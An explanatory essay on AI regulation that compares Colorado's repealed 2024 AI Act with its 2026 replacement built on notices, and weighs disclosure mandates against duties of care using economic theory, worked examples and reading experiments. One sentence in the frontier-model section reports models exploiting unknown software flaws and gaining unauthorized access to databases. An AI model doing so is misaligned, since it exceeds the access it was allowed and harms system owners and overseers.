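# Can transparency mandates substitute for duties of care in AI regulation?

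## What transparency mandates and duties of care require

In May 2024 Colorado enacted a law that required companies to take reasonable care that the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or use do not discriminate. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, an AI company sued to block it, and in May 2026 the state repealed it and enacted a replacement that consists mostly of requirements to give notices and explanations and a right to ask a human to reconsider a decision.

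Colorado had replaced a duty of care with a transparency mandate. A *duty of care* is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, regardless of what a company has disclosed. A *transparency mandate* is a legal requirement to notify people, publish information or report it, but not to make the product safer. Whether disclosure can substitute for a duty of care depends mostly on what companies, regulators and the people who receive the information do once it is disclosed.

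### Two Colorado laws

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A *consequential decision* affects access to something important, such as a job, a loan, a home, insurance or health care. The act placed duties on the *developer*, the company that builds or sells a system, and on the *deployer*, the company that uses it on or for other people. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability.

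The act also turned this general standard into a list of tasks for deployers. They had to run a risk-management program, write an impact assessment for each system at least once a year, and check every year that the system was not discriminating. A duty of care that a law spells out as tasks is a *risk-management duty*, and the European Union's AI Act also relies on this technique. If the attorney general had sued a company that met the Colorado act's detailed requirements, some of which were paperwork, the court would have presumed that the company had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to show otherwise.

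The Colorado General Assembly replaced the Colorado AI Act with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, and which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers "automated decision-making technology," software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, when that output materially influences a consequential decision. Companies must give notice before using the software, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and provide a way to correct wrong data and human review. These requirements replace the duty of reasonable care, risk-management program, impact assessment and yearly check for discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm summary, describes the result as a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

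The new act is wider in one respect because it has no size threshold, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. The old act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and the assessments, provided they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. The new act does exempt whole sectors, including most health-care decisions and much of insurance, but it still applies when hospitals and insurers hire people.

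### One applicant under both laws

Suppose a 58-year-old accountant applies for a job at a Denver company with 300 employees. The company has bought software that scores every application. She gets a low score, and the company rejects her. The software marks down people whose degrees are old, so it ranks older applicants lower, and nobody at the company or the vendor has noticed.

The 2024 act would have required the company to have a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment before she applied. The program had to be reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The assessment had to analyze whether the software posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and record the steps taken to reduce it. The vendor had to provide documentation on how it had evaluated the software for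 discrimination before selling it. A competent assessment would probably have included a comparison of scores by age, which would have shown the gap. But the act did not require that comparison, and a thin assessment could have missed the gap.

Under the 2026 act, the company must post a notice and keep records for three years. The vendor must still describe the software's intended uses, the categories of data behind it and its limitations, but it must disclose only *known* limitations and risks, whereas the 2024 act covered those "known or reasonably foreseeable." This matters here because nobody knows about the age gap, and nothing in the new act requires anyone to look for it.

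The accountant also learns different things under the two acts. The 2024 act entitled her to a plain-language description of the system, in a notice sent directly to her before the decision. After the rejection, she would have received the principal reasons for it, including how and how much the software contributed, and the type and sources of the data. Under the 2026 act, a prominent public notice before the decision is enough, such as a link near the application form. Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must send her a description of the decision and the software's role in it, and an explanation of her rights. If she asks, she can also get the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the vendor has given the company this information.

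The new list does not expressly require reasons, though the attorney general's rules may fill part of the gap. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in the rulemaking in October 2026, argues that a right to human review needs more than an invitation to appeal, because a person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before she can challenge it. That seems right, but better reasons would give the accountant only limited help. Even a full statement of reasons under the 2024 act would probably have listed something like "limited recent training." It would not have shown her that older applicants as a group score lower, because that pattern appears only across many applications and she sees only her own.

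She could demand much the same things under both acts. Each lets her correct wrong data and seek human review. The 2024 act required human review on appeal where it was "technically feasible." The 2026 act requires it "to the extent commercially reasonable," which is looser because a company with thousands of applicants can argue that reviewing them all costs too much. But the 2026 act sets stricter standards for the review itself. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. The attorney general's first draft of the rules went further and barred the reviewer from using automated decision-making tools in the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

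Correction does not help the accountant, because the graduation date in her file is accurate and the 2026 act exempts scores and predictions from correction. Human review might well save her application if she asks for it and the job is still open, but it does not change the software, which will give the next 58-year-old the same low score.

Only the attorney general can enforce either act, so she cannot sue the company for breaking the act itself. Under the 2026 act, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation that seems fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Under the 2024 act, a company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation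 through its own testing, review or user feedback and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

She can still sue for age discrimination, and compliance with the notice rules is no defense. Both acts left Colorado's ordinary discrimination law in place, and the 2026 act adds detail on how that law applies to software. A court must divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to their share in the violation, and the vendor is liable only if the employer used the product as the vendor intended. Contract clauses that make one side cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts are void. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks this change calls for an immediate review of vendor contracts.

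The 2026 act therefore goes beyond disclosure. Its review and correction rights are remedies, not transparency mandates or duties of care, and they apply to one decision at a time after it has gone wrong. Discrimination law gives a cautious employer a reason to test its software for an age gap, even though no rule requires the test. The strength of that reason depends on how likely a lawsuit is, and an applicant in the accountant's position would have to suspect discrimination and then prove it, largely from data that the employer and the vendor hold.

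### Why Colorado changed course, and where the new act stands

Pressure to rewrite the 2024 act began almost as soon as the governor signed it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that lawmakers worked on revisions for two years and that the replacement had broad support from both parties. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored the replacement. Businesses had criticized the 2024 act's risk-management and assessment requirements as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The legislature moved the act's starting date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* gave the June date in April for the act, which was the first state law of its kind.

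On April 9, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, filed suit, arguing that the act violated the constitutional right to free speech. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the act "an effort to embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. The federal government joined the suit on April 24 with an equal protection claim. It argued that a company that must monitor its system for unequal outcomes, and that faces liability if it finds them, will adjust the system by demographic group, so the duty to prevent discrimination itself leads to discrimination (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). Both plaintiffs also objected to the act's exemption for uses of AI that increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

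The repeal effort began before the suit, though the suit may have hurried it. Polis had released draft language for a replacement in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

These arguments are about cost and the constitution, and none depends on notices preventing as much discrimination as reasonable care would. The equal-protection argument is also specific to a duty to prevent discrimination, and would have little force against a duty to prevent physical injury, for example. Colorado's reversal is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers judged disclosure to be an adequate substitute, since they may have chosen it only because it was what they could pass and defend.

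Consumer advocates want more from the new act. At the October hearing on the attorney general's rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center testified for stronger rules, and it filed comments jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. When the 2024 act passed, Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* praised its rights to an explanation, to correct information and to appeal, and warned that the law would need aggressive enforcement. The new act largely keeps those rights, in altered form, but drops the provisions that required companies to find and reduce discrimination in advance. For applicants like the accountant, losing those provisions is more serious than the changes to the rights.

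Business groups at the same hearing also complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The US Chamber of Commerce asked for an analysis of compliance costs and at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligation under them. Its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026), also describes how the attorney general answered earlier requests for delay. The office would keep the start date but concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this statement is not binding. The statement could worry consumer advocates as much as businesses, since it implies that the office would mostly leave ordinary carelessness alone.

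The Colorado Department of Law, the attorney general's department, took informal comments on the rules until July 13 and filed a first draft on August 11. It issued a revised draft on October 6 and held the public hearing on October 26. The act requires final rules by January 1, 2027. Jena Griswold, who won the November election for attorney general, will take over the only office that enforces the act.

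The attorney general cannot enforce the law for now. On April 27 the court in the xAI case, with the consent of both sides, ordered the attorney general not to begin any enforcement, including an investigation, under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. According to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, and the bar lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. As of mid-November 2026, xAI had not filed it. If the final rules appear at the end of December and xAI uses its full 28 days, the request will arrive in late January, and the court will still have to decide it. The order covers violations that occur at any time during this period, so the attorney general could not pursue them later. Its wording does not limit the protection to xAI.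 From January 1, companies will therefore have a legal obligation that no public authority can enforce for some weeks or months.

### Who receives the information

Transparency mandates differ in whom they inform. A *consumer notice*, such as the accountant's letter, a consent form or a message that a company used AI, goes to the person affected. A *public report*, such as an audit summary or a company's published safety plan, is open to anyone. A *regulator report*, such as a company's account of a serious incident, goes to a public authority.

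Who receives the information matters because each of the three audiences can do different things with it. The accountant can ask for a review or apply elsewhere. A journalist or researcher with public reports from fifty employers can compare them and embarrass the worst. An attorney general can open an investigation and seek penalties. A law that informs only one of these audiences may not lead the others to act.

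Sorting the two Colorado acts by audience turns up something that the usual description of the change, from regulation to transparency, leaves out.

| Audience | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Direct notice before the decision; principal reasons after an adverse one | Posted notice; description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days of an adverse one |
| Public | Website statements on which high-risk systems a company builds or uses and how it manages the risk of discrimination | No equivalent statement |
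| Regulator | Report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination; risk policies and assessments on request | No routine report; companies keep records for three years |

Colorado cut its disclosure requirements when it removed the duty of care, rather than expanding them to replace it. The 2024 act informed all three audiences. The attorney general could demand risk policies and assessments, but the act exempted these from the state's open-records law, so the public would not have seen them. The 2026 act drops the public statements and the reports to the regulator along with the duty of care, leaving mainly the consumer notice.

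Both acts also require developers to give deployers documentation. The documentation works more like a product manual than any of the three kinds of disclosure, and its value depends on what the deployer does with it.

Transparency mandates appear throughout AI law, alone or alongside other requirements. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new decision-making act and require a fuller notice before use, covering how the system works and how to opt out. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment and only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026, along with its decision-making act, that requires operators to tell minors they are talking to an AI and to report to the attorney general every year. The Colorado Department of Law's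 *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists the reporting requirement among the subjects of its rules. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The EU's AI Act includes both transparency provisions and risk-management duties. Few of these laws require only disclosure. California's decision-making rules, for instance, generally let people either opt out or appeal to a human.

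### What it would mean to substitute

A person who argues for transparency in AI law may be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim for transparency mandates is that disclosure can replace a duty of care. On this view, companies will make their systems fair or safe without being ordered to if applicants know how a company uses software, the public can compare companies, and regulators hear about failures. A duty of care would then be an unnecessary expense.

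A more modest claim is that disclosure supports a duty. The 2024 act used disclosure this way, since an attorney general can hardly judge whether a company took reasonable care without seeing its assessments and learning of its failures. The 2026 act's notices could similarly give some support to discrimination law, because an applicant who does not know that software scored her is unlikely to question the score.

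Disclosure can also prepare for a duty. Legislators may not know what reasonable care looks like for a technology that is only a few years old. They can first require companies to publish and report what they do, then use what they learn to write the duty. Colorado did the reverse, passing the duty first and a narrower disclosure law second. Its example does not refute the argument for preparation, but it shows that a transparency law need not lead to a stronger one.

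Transparency mandates can substitute for duties of care only if the claim of replacement is true. Evidence for the other two claims is easily mistaken for evidence of replacement. For example, if a study finds that incident reports help a regulator enforce a safety standard, that is a good reason to have both the reports and the standard, but it doesn't show that the reports would have worked alone.

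A transparency mandate can substitute for a duty of care if disclosure alone would prevent about as much harm as the duty would. This comparison excludes the help that disclosure gets from human review, discrimination law or a regulator's power to order changes, which can make a transparency law look more effective than its disclosures are. The protection need not be equal, because a legislature could sensibly accept slightly weaker protection at a much lower cost. The comparison measures harm, so a notice that every applicant reads and understands counts for nothing if the same people still lose the same jobs.

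The duty of care has to be judged by the same standard: how companies would carry it out in practice, and how an office with a small budget would enforce it. An impact assessment that someone fills in once a year and nobody acts on protects no one, and it costs more than a posted notice.

The test is how many older applicants like the accountant, whom the software would have marked down unfairly, would keep their chance at the job because of a notice and a letter, compared with how many would keep it because someone had to check the scores by age beforehand. Colorado has no figures for either, because the 2024 act never came into operation and the first decisions under the 2026 act are still to come.

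## Theory: when information alone could protect people

Economists have argued that disclosure could protect people without any rule about how good a product must be. Buyers who can tell good products from bad will avoid the bad ones or pay less for them, which gives companies a reason to improve. In the purest form of this argument, no disclosure law is needed, because companies with good products will volunteer the information and buyers will infer that companies that don't have worse products.

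### How silence gives a bad product away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is a standard source for this reasoning, which economists call "unraveling." Paul Milgrom published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose hiring software is worth between $0 and $100 a month to an employer, with values spread evenly across products. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) Each seller knows what its product is worth and can prove it. If no seller discloses, employers expect the average and pay $50. A seller with an $80 product loses by staying silent, so it publishes proof, as does every other seller whose product is worth more than $50. Employers now know that the remaining products are worth $25 on average and will pay no more than that. This gives sellers with products worth between $25 and $50 a reason to disclose,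 and the process continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Industries fight disclosure laws, which they would have little reason to do if markets worked this way, since all but their worst members would already disclose. A national hospital association, for example, opposed a proposal in 2000 to make American hospitals report fatal and other serious medical errors. Businesses that don't disclose also aren't always of poor quality. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades, 48 percent of those that declined had earned an A, according to an essay in The Regulatory Review.

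The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which fail when the person an AI system might harm did not choose that system.

| Assumption | An employer or lender chooses the system | The system harms a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the product's flaws | Often fails, because a flaw may appear only across many decisions | Often fails, because the harm may depend on what users do |
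| The seller can prove quality, and lying is costly | Holds in part; experts disagree on how to measure fairness | Holds in part; tests before release can miss dangers |
| The reader notices the information and distrusts silence | Plausible for the employer, less so for the applicant | Fails; the bystander has no reason to look |
| The reader can choose something else | Holds for the employer, fails for most applicants | Fails |
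| The person who chooses also bears the harm | Fails | Fails |

A transparency mandate can fix some of these failures. It requires companies to disclose, and penalties for false statements discourage lying. It can also inform people who did not know there was anything to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist selling to customers, only some of whom know that the product might have adverse effects. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the company is to disclose, because it has no interest in alerting them. A mandate helps in that case if the unaware customers read the disclosure. But a mandate cannot give job applicants another employer to choose, or give bystanders a customer's option of not buying.

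A mandate can even make the first assumption less likely to hold. Suppose a vendor's software is equally likely to be worth $100 or $40, and the vendor doesn't know which. Untested, it sells for $70. A test costs $5, and the law requires the vendor to publish whatever it finds. Testing would leave the vendor with an average of $65, so it is better off not knowing. Colorado's 2026 act has this weakness because it covers only known limitations and risks. A law could avoid the problem by requiring companies to measure something specific, such as the gap in scores between older and younger applicants, and publish the result. That would still be a transparency mandate, since a company could publish a terrible figure and change nothing, but it would include a testing requirement taken from a risk-management duty.

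### Liability, regulation and where disclosure fits

Duties of care also work well only under certain conditions. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes people pay for harm after it happens, with regulation, which sets rules in advance. It identifies four factors that determine which is better at making people careful.

Four factors bear on the choice between liability and regulation. Knowledge favors liability when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation has the advantage when a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may expect that nobody will sue, because the threat of damages then deters it less. Administrative cost favors liability, because courts have work to do only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to supervise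 careful companies as well as careless ones.

Liability is weak in the case of the rejected accountant because she is unlikely to sue, even though the employer could pay damages and is better placed than the attorney general to find the flaw. If a developer's model helped someone attack a power grid, plenty of people would sue, but the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Both problems favor regulation. In the power grid case, though, the regulator probably knows much less about the model than the developer does, so a legislature would have good reason to use regulation and liability together.

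Disclosure can help with two of Shavell's four factors. Reports to a regulator narrow the gap between what the company knows and what the regulator knows, and notices to consumers make lawsuits more likely. Both support a duty of care rather than replace it. Disclosure cannot help when a company is unable to pay for the harm it causes, and it adds to administrative costs.

### A worked example

To compare a notice with a duty, suppose that scoring software wrongly rejects 500 job applicants and a law requires employers to send each of them a notice. Half of the applicants see it. Of those, 40 percent understand what it means for them, and 20 percent of those who understand can do something that saves the application, such as getting a human review before the job is filled. The notice protects 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent, which is 20 people.

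Suppose the law instead requires reasonable care. Employers responsible for half of the wrongful rejections ignore it, and the rest test their software and cut their wrongful rejections by 40 percent. The duty then prevents 20 percent of all wrongful rejections (0.5 × 0.4). That protects 100 people, many of whom will never learn that software scored them.

Different numbers would change the result. If employers accounting for only a tenth of the rejections obeyed, the duty would protect 20 people, the same as the notice. The 40 percent also combines several steps, since someone has to look for the flaw, find it and know how to fix it. A skeptic about duties could estimate each step separately and get a much smaller figure. The main difference is that each applicant has to get through all the steps of the notice alone, whereas an employer can fix its software once for everyone who applies.

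The share of people able to act also limits how many a notice can protect, however well it is written. If all 500 applicants saw and understood the notice, it would protect only the 100 who could act on it, no more than a duty that half the employers ignore. The limit is much higher for people choosing among several chatbots. If 80 percent of users could easily switch, a notice that half of them saw, and half of those understood, would protect 20 percent, as many as the duty. Disclosure is most likely to work in place of a duty in markets where the person reading the notice is the buyer and has alternatives.

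The example so far assumes that companies ignore the people who read the notices. But an employer that fears bad publicity, or losing good applicants, might fix its software in response to a few informed people, and the fix would help everyone else too. Suppose the employers responsible for a quarter of the wrongful rejections do this and cut them by the same 40 percent. That prevents 50 wrongful rejections, and the notice protects 4 percent of the remaining 450 applicants, for a total of 68 people protected. If the share that reacts reaches about 42 percent, the disclosure law protects as many people as the duty.

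| Illustrative case | People protected, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Notice, employers do not react | 20 |
| Notice that everyone sees and understands | 100 |
| Notice, employers behind a quarter of rejections fix their software | 68 |
| Duty, half of employers obey | 100 |
| Duty, a tenth of employers obey | 20 |
| Notice to users, bystanders harmed, companies do not react | 0 |
| Duty, bystanders harmed, half of companies obey | 100 |

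Once companies react to disclosure, whether its readers can hurt the company matters more than how many there are. This favors public reports over consumer notices, because a journalist can do a company more harm than a rejected applicant can. The pressure also protects other people only if the company can't satisfy its informed readers separately. Colorado's right to human review may weaken the pressure by letting an employer do this. The employer can review the files of the few people who complain and leave the software as it is, at least until so many complain that fixing it is cheaper.

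When an AI system harms a third party, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model's help, the notice goes to the customer instead of the victim. Notifying the victim would not help either, because a pedestrian who knows the car's error rate still has to cross the street. Disclosure can then work only if it makes companies change their behavior. In the example, companies accounting for half of the harm would have to do so for disclosure to match the duty, and customers have less reason to press them because someone else bears the harm. A duty also protects third parties if the law extends it to them.

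Cost could still favor the notice. If the notices cost $10,000 in total and the testing costs $200,000, the notice costs $500 per protected applicant and the duty costs $2,000. A legislature might reasonably decide that $2,000 is too much, or that it should require both, but the notice alone would fail to protect 80 people whom the duty would have helped.

### Whether mandated disclosure can be fixed

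In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that the low numbers reflect a failure "inherent in the technique" rather than bad drafting. They examine laws that require an expert party, such as a lender or a doctor, to give a less expert one a standard package of information for a decision. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred such laws, and surveyed the research on whether such mandates work. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails both to inform people and to improve their decisions.

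Their reason is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose a problem that information can solve, decide how much of it people need and write a clear standard. Companies must interpret the standard, collect the data and avoid complying in a way that informs nobody. Then the reader must receive the information, understand it and weigh it. If ten steps are all necessary and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chain succeeds about 11 percent of the time. The worked example has only three steps, so it is favorable to disclosure by comparison.

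Ben-Shahar and Schneider later expanded the argument into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). In the review *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) recounts their case that people dislike making decisions and sensibly skip most of the disclosures they receive. By the book's count, a typical mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents, and each new one takes attention from the others. Simplifying them has limits because the decisions themselves are complicated. The annual percentage rate condenses a loan into one figure, but it doesn't show whether a borrower should prefer a lower rate or a lower monthly payment. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also expect any simplified form to grow again, since lawmakers see almost no burden in each extra disclosure. Congress passed a law to simplify loan disclosures in 1980, 12 years after the original act, and the same complaints returned after the 2008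 financial crisis.

They also claim that disclosure mandates displace better regulation. A legislator who has voted for a notice can tell voters that the problem is solved. If that happens often, comparing a notice with a duty understates the harm of relying on notices, because passing the notice also makes the duty less likely. Colorado does not settle whether notices have this effect, since its legislature was under pressure to remove the duty whether or not it passed notices in its place.

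Critics have replied that the book overlooks how mandates affect companies. The Regulatory Review essay that reports the Maricopa figures argues that mandates can work through companies' fear of looking bad, even when customers hardly respond. After Medicare, the federal health insurance program, published ratings of dialysis centers, death rates fell at the poorly rated centers although their patient numbers did not change. In terms of the worked example, the essay claims that the share of companies that react can be large even when the share of people who act is close to zero. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's chain of steps ends with the reader, so it does not refute that claim.

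The same essay points out that a mandate can produce knowledge as well as spread it. When Congress required rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles, manufacturers had to quantify the risk and could no longer claim not to know it. Such a mandate requires a measurement, so a vendor cannot simply choose not to test. The essay is less convincing when it argues that minimum quality standards would require no better data than disclosure does. That is probably true of a numerical standard, but a general duty of reasonable care does not need one published measure for all companies, since a court can look at what a particular company did.

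A second essay in The Regulatory Review argues that the book overreaches, citing energy-efficiency labels, fuel-economy figures and greenhouse gas reporting as cases in which disclosure may work. It argues that having to report a number can prompt a company to review its own conduct. It also cites driver's licenses, passports and tax returns as successful mandated disclosures. Those examples fall outside Ben-Shahar and Schneider's definition, because the information goes to the government and nobody uses it to choose a product. But they show the limits of the book's thesis, which is a strong argument against relying on consumer notices but applies much less to reports made to regulators or public reports that specialists read. The essay's best example is securities law, but disclosure does not work alone there, because investors and the government can both sue over false statements.

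Bubb accepts most of the critique of disclosures that try to instruct people, but notes that other disclosures aim only to influence them. Psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate thinking from fast, intuitive thinking, and a warning that works on intuition does not need careful study. In the worked example, such a warning would remove the step of understanding. That could help someone decide whether to start smoking, but the accountant has no such decision to make. Bubb rejects a presumption for or against disclosure and wants researchers to test each mandate. The theory supports this, because the shares that decide the outcome are matters of fact.

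### Positions in the AI debate

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues call transparency a "half measure," a policy too weak or indecisive for the risks of AI. They say the same of efforts to reduce bias, voluntary ethics codes and individual control over data. They consider transparency necessary, but want lawmakers to combine it with duties of care and of loyalty to the people who rely on a company, rules for system design, a right to sue, and bans on the most dangerous uses.

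Hartzog and colleagues draw on ten limits of transparency that the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford identified. One is that seeing inside a system changes nothing if no institution can use the information or if the people in charge are not vulnerable to exposure. In the terms of the worked example, the share of people who can act and the share of companies that react are both low. Hartzog and colleagues would be wrong about a market where either share was high, such as one with many competing chatbots and customers who switch readily. Their position fits the model well for hiring, lending and harm to bystanders.

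Some of their criticism also applies to duties. They warn that industry has turned audits, assessments and similar procedures into box-checking. In the worked example, an employer that only checks boxes counts as complying, but the 40 percent reduction falls to zero.

Hartzog and colleagues ask for stronger rules, but in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that many proposed AI rules would achieve their aims. They conclude from earlier research that disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. The worked example includes understanding and action but assumes the notice is true. If half the notices were wrong in a way that misled the reader, the number of people protected would fall from 20 to 10. False or incomplete disclosure is a realistic worry. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, left its face-scanning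 technology out of a mandatory public list of AI uses because it did not class the technology as AI.

Guha and colleagues suggest aiming disclosures at the moments when someone has a choice to make, such as when an organization buys an AI system or a doctor decides whether to follow its recommendation. They also favor figures on how well a system performs over details of how it was built. This is good advice, and it implies that the accountant's employer is a better audience than the accountant, because the employer can compare vendors and refuse to buy. But the employer's main reason to care about an age gap is discrimination law, so the information would protect the accountant largely because a duty already exists.

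They are just as cautious about the alternatives. When they wrote, they saw no federal agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems, and they thought private auditors would be hard to keep independent. If nobody can check whether companies meet a duty, few of them will.

Disclosure can also fail when the details people need to challenge a decision stay secret. In the Netherlands, tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials told people who tried to challenge the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Telling these families that an algorithm was involved would have given them almost nothing to act on.

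An explanation might not have been enough either. Many techniques for explaining a complex model build a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Different techniques can give different reasons for the same decision, so a company that chooses the technique has some control over which reasons people see. Access to the system would let researchers and regulators check these explanations, though most applicants could do little with it. Secrecy therefore lowers both the share of people able to act and the share of companies that face pressure. But removing it would only make redress possible, and someone would still need the power to order it.

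### Disclosing first and regulating later

California has taken a different approach for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on their safety, and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" policy in which companies disclose what they know about their models' risks and how they manage those risks, and independent parties check the claims.

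Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but insufficient, and their main historical example is tobacco. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying to create doubt in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack that smoking might be hazardous. The report argues that the companies lobbied against stronger warnings and that these would have reduced smoking further, which is plausible but hard to prove. The warning law did not bring out the companies' internal evidence, which became public largely through liability lawsuits. Those lawsuits ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

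The report also points out that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. In the worked example, the share of people able to act is therefore zero, so the case for disclosure has to rest on companies reacting or on governments learning something. *Trust but Verify* (November 10, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, relies mainly on what governments learn. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The Carnegie report says SB 53, the transparency law California passed in 2025, "will not, and should not, be the final chapter," and the law is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

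This claim is that disclosure helps a legislature write a better duty later, which can be true even if disclosure protects almost nobody in the meantime. Suppose a legislature could either pass a crude duty now that protects 50 people a year, or require only notices for two years, protecting 20 people a year, and use what it learns to write a duty that protects 100. Waiting leaves 60 more people unprotected during the first two years but protects 50 more in each year after that, so it has protected more people in total a little over three years from the start. If the better duty has only an even chance of passing, and the notices simply continue if it fails, that takes eight years on average. Waiting looks worse still if the legislature could have improved the crude duty over time.

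The calculation also assumes that the amount of harm is similar each year, so it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that could happen during the two years of waiting. The Carnegie report says that some risks of frontier models are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. Evidence about these risks is therefore more valuable, but waiting to collect it is also more dangerous.

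Evidence is useful for writing later rules only if it is reliable, and people disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. According to the Carnegie report, the law's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. According to the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that on September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether and how to require independent verification. Verification would make it harder for companies to mislead the state. But a developer could pass verification with an honest report about a dangerous model, because no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before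 release (Moses, 2026).

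## Experiments on consent forms, privacy notices and loan disclosures

The worked example used invented figures for the share of people who see a notice, understand it and can act on it. Researchers have measured similar shares for older consumer notices, such as privacy policies, medical consent forms and loan documents. Marotta-Wurgler (2012) says in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that a contract disclosure works only if more people read the contract and reading it affects their decisions. Most experiments test only one of these steps.

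### Whether people read

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, as the law professor Jeff Sovern notes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They could accept the privacy policy unseen or open it first, and 74 percent accepted it unseen. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but half of those who opened it spent 14 seconds or less on it.

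Every participant then had to go through NameDrop's terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read. On average, they spent 51 seconds. One clause let NameDrop share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent of participants accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses.

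Students might be unusually careless, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, reported a similar test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. In a 2019 survey report, 65 percent of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. In the experiment, 77.6 percent skipped the policy, which allowed NameDrop to turn on a user's camera or microphone at any time. The terms of service demanded a kidney or other "redundant organ," and 83.4 percent accepted them. About 17 percent refused, compared with 7 percent of the students, though some may have refused for other reasons.

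Participants in both experiments lost nothing by skipping the terms, because no court would enforce a contract for a child or a kidney. The researchers also told the older participants that they were reviewing a site before its launch and could have their accounts deleted afterward.

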